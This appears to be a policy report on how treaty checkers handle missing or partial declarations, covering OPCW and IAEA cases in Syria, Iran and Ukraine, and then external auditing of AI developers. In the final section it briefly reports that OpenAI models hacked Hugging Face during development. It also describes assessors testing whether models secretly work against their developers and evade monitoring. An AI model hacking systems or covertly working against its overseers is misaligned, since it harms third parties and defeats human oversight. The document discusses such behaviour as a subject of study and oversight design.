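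| Submarine fuel | Depends on the agreed amount and period | Yes | Depends on the talks |
| Iran's refusal of access since 2025 | No, it extends to undamaged facilities | No | No report on the bombed sites |

A signatory can acquire a new secret after it has made its secrecy claims, so the rules need a way to add claims later. A signatory that adds one should offer more substitute evidence than usual, because the checker has more reason to doubt its motives. The same applies to an AI developer that redacts a safety report after an incident. If a claim fails the test, the checker should report less assurance about that signatory, even if it has found no breach.

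## Helping signatories that cannot yet report

Some governments have few secrets but can't compile a report. Managed access, such as shrouding a machine before an inspection, doesn't help them because it is meant to protect secrets. They need staff, laws and records, some of which other countries and international organisations can help supply.

### Why the reports don't arrive

Staff turnover and lost knowledge contribute to weak reports on chemical weapons laws. In 2025 a few governments also told the OPCW that they had too few people and not enough technical expertise.

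The reasons for not passing the laws at all are more varied. Some governments have more urgent problems, and in others the ministries involved disagree or don't coordinate. After an election, officials may have to explain the convention to new ministers. Several countries lose track of a bill because staff leave, while only a few say they lack the expertise to write one. Visiting lawyers can help with the writing, but they can't make a parliament vote on the bill. Of the 27 states with no reported law in mid-2025, 25 had told the OPCW that they were working on a draft. Three of these, the Gambia, Niger and Somalia, had dropped earlier drafts and planned to start again.

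The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute, studied similar problems in nuclear safeguards. In 2022 and 2023 it worked with VERTIC, a British organisation that specialises in verification, to interview officials from 17 states. Mayhew, in *Understanding States' Experience in Safeguards*, describes several of their experiences:

- Sri Lanka began preparing legislation for an additional protocol before the IAEA's Board approved the protocol in 2018. The legal expert responsible resigned and emigrated in 2019, and the government had not managed to hire a replacement.
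- Saint Lucia's officials often struggled to get permission to spend a few days at a training course in Vienna. In countries with few foreign embassies, an official may also have to travel abroad just to apply for the visa.
- Cameroon didn't know how simple it was to amend its small quantities protocol. It did so in 2019, after the IAEA's director general wrote to it and officials heard an explanation at the agency's General Conference.
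- Benin wanted radiotherapy for cancer patients, which gave it a reason to bring its safeguards agreement into force and pass a nuclear law.

All 17 states had recently taken a formal step on safeguards, such as concluding an agreement or updating an old one. The study is therefore better evidence of how governments overcome obstacles than of what stops those that do nothing. It also doesn't measure whether any state's reports improved. The officials did point out that a very small office may fail to answer a letter because it is overworked, so regular reminders are worth sending.

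Carrying out safeguards is harder than amending a protocol. *Challenges in Implementation of Safeguards in SQP States* lists Cameroon's difficulties in writing regulations, setting up an effective accounting system and collecting information from domestic organisations.

### COMPASS

Cameroon later got help through COMPASS, a programme the IAEA launched in 2020 to strengthen national systems for nuclear accounting. The IAEA says any state with a safeguards agreement can apply. The pilot ran until March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. A regular cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana.

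The IAEA's *Progress brief* describes how the programme works. Experts visit the country and assess six areas, including its laws, nuclear accounts, trade controls and staffing. The government and the IAEA then agree a workplan with a timetable and performance indicators, and the IAEA finds up to three partner countries to provide training or advice. In Bangladesh, for example, the IAEA trained the regulator's staff in nuclear accounting and held a mock inspection at the Rooppur power plant.

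COMPASS mostly doesn't serve the states with the least to report. Among its 11 participants, Bangladesh and Türkiye have been building nuclear power plants, and Saudi Arabia and Bolivia have been building research reactors. None of the 11 was still using the original small quantities protocol at the start of 2026. Spending scarce money this way is defensible, because a country with a power plant has far more material to account for, but it leaves the smallest offices to rely on ordinary training courses. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA trained at least 358 people from 147 states, or fewer than three per state on average, so a small country could lose much of the benefit if two people resigned.

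The programme also depends on voluntary funding. Nine governments had paid towards the 2024–2026 cycle by the end of its first year, including Saudi Arabia, which had received help during the pilot.

### Legal reviews and mentors

The OPCW reviews national laws clause by clause when a government asks. Between August 2024 and July 2025 it did this for six states, then held sessions with officials from two of them, Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe, to go through the gaps in their laws. It also pairs an experienced National Authority with one that needs support. India has exchanged visits with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala.

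A separate programme serves politicians in countries close to passing a law. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, spent three days at the OPCW's headquarters discussing their bill and presented a plan for adopting it. OPCW (2026) reports that the country adopted the law that September. Because the programme selects countries in the final stages, the bill might have passed without the visit. But the visit did address a common obstacle by involving the people who needed convincing.

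### Resolution 1540

In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A council committee tracks progress with help from a group of experts.

The experts fill in a matrix for each country, a table that lists the resolution's duties alongside the measures they have found. They draw on the country's own reports, other official documents and information from international organisations (International Peace Institute, 2012). The committee publishes the matrix if the government consents. The government can correct or update the matrix, which is easier for an overworked ministry than writing a report from scratch.

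Governments can also ask the committee for help directly or ask it to match them with a donor. According to the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI, 2024), the request must name the kind of help needed, such as drafting a law or supplying equipment, and the paragraph of the resolution it relates to. In a November 2025 UN statement, the committee's chair reported that 46 states and 20 organisations were offering help, but that there had been only five new requests that year.

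Demand is probably higher than five requests suggest. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that governments still complain of limited access to technical assistance. The offers may not meet their needs, or the countries struggling most may lack the staff to write a precise request. The committee is also short of people, with only six of its expert group's nine posts filled in March 2026, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the council's work.

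### Outputs and outcomes

Agencies can easily count workshops, which are outputs. The outcome that matters to a checker is a more accurate, complete or punctual declaration, and the published results rarely go that far:

| Help | Output | Reported change | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS pilot | 96 activities in seven states | New laws, regulations or procedures across the seven | Whether nuclear accounts improved |
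| COMPASS in 2024 | 16 activities in four states | Agreed workplans | Whether nuclear accounts improved |
| OPCW visit by the Marshall Islands | Three days of meetings | A new law two months later | Whether officials apply it |
| OPCW mentoring | Exchange visits by three pairs | None yet, though the OPCW expects progress | Any effect on declarations |

The figure of 96 comes from the IAEA's *COMPASS* page, which also quotes a Malaysian official calling the programme a "game changer" that helped her agency find gaps and revise its rules. Her view is informed, but one participant's good experience doesn't show how well the programme worked elsewhere. Half of the 16 activities in 2024 were launch events and bilateral meetings. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the IAEA had completed the cycle. The IAEA had planned a final report and a long-term evaluation.

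A useful evaluation would compare declarations before and after the help, and include similar states that got none. Suppose helped states used to file 60 days late and now file 20 days late, while similar states went from 60 days to 40 without help. The help would then appear to account for about 20 of the 40 days' improvement, though that might be an overestimate, because governments that apply for help are probably keener to report. The IAEA and the OPCW already know when declarations arrive and how often they need correcting, so they could do much of this evaluation without asking the states for anything new.

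### Sharing the work through a regional body

Countries can also pool their accounting and inspections, so that each one doesn't need a full set of specialists. Hiroshima for Peace gives the two main examples, Euratom in the European Union and ABACC, an agency run by Argentina and Brazil. They divide the work differently:

| | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the regional accounts | The European Commission, from reports that plant operators send it directly | ABACC, from reports that operators send through their national authorities |
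| Who inspects for the region | Commission inspectors | Argentine inspectors in Brazil, and Brazilian inspectors in Argentina |
| Who reports to the IAEA | The Commission | ABACC |

Under its agreements, the IAEA must verify the regional findings and reach its own conclusions while avoiding needless duplication. Inspectors from both sides often visit a plant together and share cameras and instruments, but the IAEA can also take its own measurements and samples. The IAEA and the European Commission also jointly developed software to review monitoring data. Shared tools save money, but a hidden fault could cause errors in both inspectorates' findings, so the IAEA has to test the tools itself before relying on them.

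Pooling nuclear accountants is a good way for countries to deal with staff turnover. If each accountant has a 25 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, a country with only one has the same chance of losing all its expertise. If four countries share an office of four, the chance that all four accountants leave that year is about 0.4 per cent, provided their decisions are unrelated.

But neither Euratom nor ABACC was set up to help states with almost no nuclear staff. Their members include countries with large nuclear industries, and staff at each site still have to measure the material and record the result. Leaving a pool is also expensive. When Britain left Euratom's system at the end of 2020, its regulator had to take over the accounting and inspections, and had to hire and train people despite the country's decades of nuclear experience. A pool for small states could start by handling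 only the paperwork. Officials in the Vienna study wanted regional bodies such as the African Commission on Nuclear Energy to do more.

### Is the problem capacity or will?

How much assistance can help depends on why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes attribute most non-compliance to unclear rules, limited capacity and the time it takes to change a country's practices. They argue that states usually accept treaties that suit their interests and intend to keep them, so the best response to a lapse is to clarify the duty, discuss the problem and help the state comply. They consider sanctions costly and rarely worthwhile.

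In 1996 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties are shallow: they require little that states wouldn't do anyway. States have more to gain by cheating on a demanding treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement. A high compliance rate under a shallow treaty is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding one.

Suppose a report takes an untrained office 8 units of effort, and its government values good standing at only 5 units. The government won't report. If training cuts the effort to 2, it will report without being threatened. Suppose a second government gets the same training, but an honest report would also end an illicit trade worth 20 to it. Reporting would leave it 17 worse off, so it will stay silent unless silence brings a penalty greater than 17.

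Chayes and Chayes would expect many governments to be in the first position, and assistance to raise reporting widely. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect assistance to work for easy duties and fail for demanding ones. Better filing of simple forms fits both theories, so it can't settle the dispute. Replies to the OPCW's yearly questionnaire rose from 53 in 2014 to 136 in 2025, which the OPCW attributes partly to more reminders and follow-up. But answering a questionnaire takes a government very little effort, and the number of countries with complete national laws has grown much more slowly.

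Some cases point to either a lack of capacity or a lack of motivation. Cameroon acted once it understood the procedure, without the threat of a penalty. Iceland, Andorra and San Marino have incomplete chemical weapons laws, and the OPCW says they have difficulty giving the subject priority, which more training is unlikely to fix. The Montreal Protocol's fund is harder to classify because it paid for developing countries' capacity and also changed what compliance cost them.

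Syria may have both problems. Its new government has invited the OPCW in and handed over 34 boxes of documents from the old chemical weapons programme. But when an OPCW team went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and the Syrian officials with the team didn't know where they were. The government said the next day that the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Better record-keeping might have prevented this if it was a mistake, but not if someone wanted to get rid of evidence, so it makes sense to offer the training and keep inspecting.

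### Designing help that can end

Templates are the cheapest form of help. A form that shows last year's answers lets a new official see what a predecessor sent. The IAEA's online portal, which 127 states had joined by June 2025, keeps a log of past exchanges for this purpose. But a busy official may approve last year's mistakes, so the form should require fresh entries for anything likely to change, such as imports. It should also explain basic distinctions, since some officials in the Vienna study needed help telling nuclear material, which they must report under safeguards, from other radioactive material.

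In a small country the same person often handles safeguards, nuclear safety and export controls, so checkers could also coordinate their forms and training. Guinea-Bissau combined some of this work itself by using a commission set up for Resolution 1540 to deal with safeguards.

Deadlines work better when everyone knows what happens if a signatory misses one. A checker could send a reminder after 30 days, offer practical help after 60, and announce after a year that it cannot give any assurance about that signatory, much as the IAEA does for states with the original small quantities protocol. This seems fairer than a fine, which would take money from a government that may already be short of it. A junior official can also show the published consequence to a minister who keeps putting the report off.

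Advisers should help officials write the report but not write it for them, because a polished declaration by a foreign consultant can hide that nobody in the country could produce the next one. The help can reasonably end once the country has filed two punctual, accurate reports in a row without an adviser, at least one of them after the responsible official has changed. The people who set up a country's accounts shouldn't later judge them. The IAEA's safeguards department runs both COMPASS and the inspections, so it needs separate staff for each.

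Some signatories will never pass that test at a reasonable cost. An island with a few items of nuclear material doesn't need a full-time accountant. If the accountants it trains soon leave, a permanent regional office would probably cost less than training a replacement every few years.

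## Judging a signatory whose report is missing or partial

Some signatories send no report even after reminders and training, and others send one with large gaps. How much more suspicious this should make the checker depends mostly on how often similar signatories stay silent when they have nothing to hide.

### The same silence from three signatories

Bayes' rule gives the chance of a breach once a report has failed to arrive:

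*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

Here *p* is the chance of a breach before the deadline, *b* is the share of signatories in breach that stay silent, and *c* is the share of compliant signatories that stay silent. The table below uses invented rates for illustration, and every signatory starts with a 5 per cent chance of being in breach.

| Signatory | Silent when compliant | Silent when in breach | Chance of breach after silence |
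|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reporter, short of staff and records | 50% | 70% | About 7% |
| Strong reporter | 2% | 40% | About 51% |
| Signatory that keeps everything secret | 90% | 95% | 5.3% |

Out of 1,000 strong reporters, 50 would be in breach, and 20 of those would stay silent. Of the 950 compliant ones, 19 would also stay silent, so about half of the silent signatories would be in breach. Out of 1,000 weak reporters, 35 in breach and 475 compliant ones would stay silent, so only about 7% of the silent signatories would be in breach.

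Receiving a report is only mildly reassuring, because some signatories in breach file false ones. It lowers the chance of a breach to about 3 per cent for all three kinds of signatory.

Nobody has measured these rates, and the result for the strong reporter depends heavily on them. If compliant strong reporters stay silent 10 per cent of the time instead of 2, the chance of a breach after silence falls from 51 per cent to 17. It also falls to 17 per cent if the starting chance is 1 per cent instead of 5. If signatories in breach take care to file as reliably as compliant ones, silence doesn't change the chance of a breach at all. The result for the weak reporter depends much less on these rates. Even if every weak reporter in breach stayed silent, the chance of a breach after silence would stay below 10 per cent.

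A checker can estimate *c* roughly from the filing records of similar signatories, since most of them are probably compliant. *b* is much harder to estimate because there are few confirmed breaches. A second missing report adds less evidence than the first if both have the same cause. A post that was vacant last March may well be vacant this March, so the checker shouldn't count the two missing reports as independent evidence.

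### Syria's incomplete declaration

The OPCW had to judge an incomplete declaration from Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013 and declared 26 locations. Measured against its own declaration, Syria had almost finished disarming. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

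But OPCW specialists kept finding things that Syria's declaration didn't explain. Since 2014 they have raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors couldn't verify. The OPCW pursued these gaps for more than 11 years and consistently reported that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete.

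That finding alone brought no penalty. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Abdulghany traces the eventual penalty to an April 2020 report in which OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in March 2017. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, along with any others it had, and to settle the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office. AP (2026) reports that no member had received such a sanction before.

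Losing these rights didn't persuade Assad's government to disclose more, and the OPCW made real progress only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as well as a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels.

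On 15 June 2026 the new government added facilities, materials and munitions to the declaration. On 9 July the council restored Syria's rights by consensus. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the council welcomed the amended declaration and Syria's help with verification. The same day, the council approved arrangements for checking and destroying some of the newly declared material. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

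Russia, Assad's former ally, still objects. Its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of dragging out the process to find "so-called concealed elements" of the programme, according to The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026). The bombs found in May make that complaint hard to defend.

Syria also shows that a missing report can be weak evidence of noncooperation. Syria's monthly report hadn't arrived when the OPCW issued its May update, but Syrian officials were helping inspectors at undeclared sites at the time. Earlier, under Assad, Syria had filed its declaration while hiding weapons.

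### Iran's changing access

Some of the gaps in what Iran discloses go back to February 2021, when the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make its centrifuges. Most date from the Israeli and American bombing of June 2025. Inspectors' access has changed several times since then:

| Period | Undamaged facilities | Facilities bombed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July and August 2025 | Bushehr power plant only, in late August | None |
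| By November 2025, until February 2026 | Many | None |
| March to May 2026 | None | None |
| Early June 2026 | Bushehr only | None |
| Autumn 2026 | Bushehr only | None |

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. Even so, the IAEA reported in March 2026 that Iran had continued to open undamaged facilities. The agency stopped all inspections when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Murphy reports that by November it had returned only to Bushehr.

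This pattern partly supports Iran's argument that military attacks keep inspectors out. But the bombed facilities stayed closed during the pause in the fighting too, and Iran could have supplied some of the missing information without opening them. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the plant's design at an office in Tehran instead. By November it still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

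Fear of more air strikes might explain this, but a shortage of staff can't, because Iran managed to update its design information for all three units at Bushehr.

Much of the dispute is therefore about *c*, the chance that a compliant state in Iran's position would also stay silent. If Western governments are right that nothing technical prevents access, Iran is close to the strong reporter in the illustration. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. If he is right, Iran is closer to the signatory that keeps everything secret. With the illustration's figures, changing only *c* in this way lowers the chance of a breach from 51 per cent to about 5 per cent. Few governments would start at 5 per cent for Iran, though, given its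 earlier undeclared activities and its stock of highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA could describe what it was able to verify without settling this question. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without reports and access it couldn't conclude that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. It then drew no conclusion for 2025 about the material previously declared at several facilities. In October its director general, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at the UN Security Council to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

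### Ukraine's unreachable material

Inspectors still cannot reach some of Ukraine's declared nuclear material because of conditions outside the country's control, so the IAEA again did not draw its broader conclusion about Ukraine for 2025. The European Union notes that the IAEA could still draw its narrower conclusion.

This gap provides almost no evidence about whether Ukraine is complying. If fighting or a foreign army would keep inspectors out whether or not Ukraine was complying, *b* and *c* are equal and the chance of a breach doesn't change. The gap still reduces assurance, because someone other than the Ukrainian government could remove the material without inspectors noticing. The IAEA therefore had good reason to withhold its strongest finding without blaming Ukraine.

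Losing that finding did not lead to an accusation either. The IAEA has kept inspecting what it can reach, helping Ukraine with nuclear safety and security, and reporting regularly to its Board.

### Keeping "no conclusion" separate

Different IAEA findings answer different questions. For 2024 the IAEA could vouch only for declared material in 61 states with an additional protocol and 31 without one. Those 92 states make up the second row of this table:

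| Finding | What it means | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful activities | 75 states for 2024 |
| Declared material only | The material the state declared stayed in peaceful activities | 92 states for 2024, including Iran, and Ukraine for 2025 |
| Selected items or facilities only | The agency can vouch for those items but not for the whole country | Five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan for 2024 |
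| No conclusion | The agency couldn't check enough to decide | 15 states for 2024, and material at several Iranian facilities for 2025 |
| Non-compliance | The Board finds that a state broke its safeguards obligations | Iran in June 2025 |

The findings in Iran's three rows are consistent. Inspectors could account for its declared material in 2024 but not after the bombing, and the non-compliance finding concerned undeclared material and activities.

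In its June 2025 resolution, the Board also found, in separate paragraphs, that Iran was in non-compliance and that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The second finding is a weaker accusation but still has legal consequences. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can report a state to the Security Council if the IAEA can't verify that the state has diverted nothing, even without proof of a diversion. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

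If "no conclusion" counted as compliance, any signatory could keep a clean record by refusing to report. If it counted as a breach, a country that had hidden weapons would receive the same label as Ukraine and the small states that get no conclusion because they still have the original small quantities protocol. Other governments would soon stop taking the label seriously.

However, a separate category can leave a case unresolved for a long time because it suits both sides. A signatory in breach will usually prefer "no conclusion" to filing an honest report, which would expose it, or a false one, which inspectors might disprove. Its critics may also accept the label because it lets them end a meeting without a confrontation. Syria's declaration had a similar status for years, and Syria first lost rights under the convention seven and a half years after joining it.

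Waiting also destroys evidence. Inspectors use seals, cameras and regular visits to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where material has been since they last measured it. The IAEA confirmed in June 2026 that it had lost this record for the declared material at Iran's bombed facilities. The agency had warned in November 2025 that the longer it went without checking Iran's inventories, the greater the risk that it could no longer give assurance about them.

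A later recount may not make up for a missing or partial report. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 42 kilograms of uranium contain the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 needed for roughly one bomb. Iran had 440.9 kilograms at that enrichment in June 2025, so one bomb's worth is just over 9 per cent of the stock. If bombing made a tenth of the stock unrecoverable, inspectors could measure everything else and still not rule out that Iran had kept enough for a bomb.

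A finding of "no conclusion" should give the cause, the date the gap began, what the signatory could do to end it, and the date on which the checker must take the next step.

### An order of response

A reasonable order starts with the cheapest explanation and leaves political penalties until last:

| Step | What the checker does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks a precise question and sets a date for the answer | No answer comes, or the answer conflicts with other evidence |
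| Help | Offers training, equipment or a visit that addresses the stated problem | The signatory refuses suitable help, or uses it and leaves the same gap |
| Extra access | Asks to see the site or records, or equivalent evidence if they are secret | The signatory refuses both access and a substitute, or inspectors find something undeclared |
| Public notice | Publishes the gap, its likely cause and what it prevents the checker from confirming | The gap outlasts a fixed deadline although the signatory could close it |
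| Referral | Sends the case to a body that can impose penalties | The signatory closes the gap, or agrees to steps that the checker can verify |

Helping weak reporters makes their later silence more informative. Suppose training cuts the share of compliant weak reporters that stay silent from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, while 70 per cent of those in breach still stay silent. If a signatory misses one report, gets the training and then misses the next, the chance that it is in breach rises from about 7 per cent after the first miss to 34 per cent after the second. That is high enough to justify a visit, but the signatory is still more likely to be compliant than not.

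Training won't reveal much about a signatory that can report but keeps everything secret, so the checker should go straight from clarification to managed access or substitute evidence. The offer to examine the Isfahan plant's design in Tehran was a good example, because it required much less than a visit to a bombed site. When a signatory turns down several such offers, those refusals are stronger evidence than its original silence.

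The checker should also move faster when the gap could conceal more harm. A year of reminders is reasonable for a missing trade form from a small island but far too slow for highly enriched uranium, which inspectors would normally check every month. If the material a signatory can't account for is enough for a bomb, the checker should ask for access and notify other members immediately, even if it is also offering help.

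The steps can also overlap in less urgent cases. In November 2025 the OPCW sent its council members a list of the equipment, expertise and training that Syria needed to finish declaring and destroying its weapons. Inspectors kept visiting suspected sites while governments considered what to provide.

Public notice works only if it is specific. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) complains that the IAEA's June report said less about where Iran's enriched uranium might be than Grossi had said in interviews. Other governments need some of this detail to judge the danger, but publishing locations could help someone choose targets. The checker can publish the amount of material, the date of the last inspection and the requests the signatory has refused, and give the locations to member governments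 in confidence.

For Ukraine, the checker should stop at public notice, because a referral would put pressure on a government that can't remove the obstacle. The checker should still review the case every year, since the obstacle could disappear while the gap remains.

The checker's staff should be able to take the first four steps on their own evidence. Referral is a political decision and belongs with member governments, but they should have to vote on it by a fixed deadline so that they can't avoid the question by leaving it off the agenda.

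Referral also doesn't always produce the missing information. Assad's government kept withholding information after losing its vote, and Grossi's appeal to the Security Council didn't get inspectors into Iran's bombed facilities. The checker also can't control what governments do with its findings. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board's finding of non-compliance. That timing may make other governments more afraid of admitting a gap, even though it doesn't show that the finding caused the attack.

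### Moving back down

A signatory that starts cooperating needs a way to regain its standing. Syria was originally supposed to get its rights back only after completing every measure demanded in 2020. In November 2025 the members changed this test through OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Executive Council decide after "taking into account any progress made" and specified that the change set no precedent. The council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although Syria still hadn't met the original test. All 19 issues had remained open two weeks after Syria amended its declaration.

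The original test would have discouraged honesty. A government that opened more sites would probably find more weapons to declare, and so have more work to finish before it could vote again. The new government also hadn't created the problem. But "any progress" is a very low standard, and by restoring all three rights at once, the council gave up a possible reward for settling the remaining issues.

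Members could have returned the rights in stages. Syria might have regained its vote when it opened its sites and amended the declaration, and its right to sit on the council when inspectors confirmed the new declaration was complete. Writing these stages into the original penalty would also have shown Assad's officials what they could gain by disclosing part of the programme, though nothing in their record suggests they would have accepted.

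## Checking AI developers and government AI programmes under one standard

AI has no equivalent of the OPCW, whose staff could keep questioning Syria's declaration for more than 11 years. Outsiders now examine models inside the leading AI companies only by invitation, on terms that vary by company. Government testing is even harder for outsiders to judge, and most methods that rival states could use to check each other are still only research proposals.

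### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The behaviour that led OpenAI's models to hack Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may also come from models a company uses internally, and those risks depend partly on how well the company monitors the models.

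An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with continuing access to its systems. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started working this way. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

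These terms improve on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a METR review that relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication. It redacted nothing, and its comments didn't change METR's conclusions. But a veto weakens even the reviews a company allows, because readers can't know whether the company blocked others.

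In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outsiders "employee-like access". The programme that the company announced on 16 November is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give many of the terms:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
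| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and probably its monitoring system | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
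| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for delays in publication. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove the supporting evidence. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, much as OPCW inspectors must describe how much access they received.

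The limits on talking to staff have drawn the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

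Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken, but this one gives OpenAI influence over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. It helps that Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm or deny something, since readers can then ask why.

Transluce's agreement has a bigger gap, because the team can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Part of the case for embedding assessors was that these unreleased models may be more dangerous than released ones. The team will examine at least one of them, and its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

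METR has already piloted a single process at four companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Every redacted report should include a statement like this, because it helps readers judge how far to trust what remains without revealing the company's secrets. The pilot is the closest thing so far to a common check on frontier developers, but all four companies volunteered for it.

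### Who sets the auditors' standards

Under the White House Accord, six companies must hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. OpenAI says its embedded assessors are a way of keeping that promise. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though the programme falls short of Altman's own pledge. The accord lets companies define the scope of their oversight, so a brief review of one training run and a year-long review from inside the company could both count.

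Companies, evaluators and governments could each set a stricter standard. Anthropic has published its own criteria, under which an evaluator needs expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Evaluators have something like a draft in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. AEF-1 covers evaluators' working conditions, so an assessment could meet the standard and still find that a model is dangerous. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations.

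Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and lacks independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside.

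The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares its assessors to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't end its own supervision. Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field, and a strict ban on them might exclude many of the people qualified to do the work. Rotating assessors between companies would help, and so would having a second evaluator repeat part of each assessment.

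Some critics have an interest too, because they sell audits and would gain customers if the rules required more auditing. Apollo published its case for embedded evaluators in September, while it was preparing to become one. Its point about the Hugging Face hack may still be right, and outsiders can test it against the record. But the people who sell audits shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much auditing is enough.

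Payment creates a similar problem. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. That removes one conflict of interest, but charities may not be able to fund this work at every developer for years. It would be better for companies to pay a levy to a regulator, which would choose and pay the auditors. This would also stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor. New York already makes large developers cover a share of its regulator's costs.

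### Government tests that outsiders cannot see

The US government also tests some models before release, on terms that aren't public. Sometimes outsiders see only the result. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Outsiders could tell from this that officials saw some risk, but not how serious it was or what would resolve it.

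A release after a secret test is weak evidence of safety, because outsiders don't know how good the test was. Suppose 10 per cent of models have a dangerous flaw, and the government never blocks a sound one. If its test stops 80 per cent of flawed models, a released model has about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed. If the test stops only 10 per cent, the chance is about 9 per cent, almost the same as with no test.

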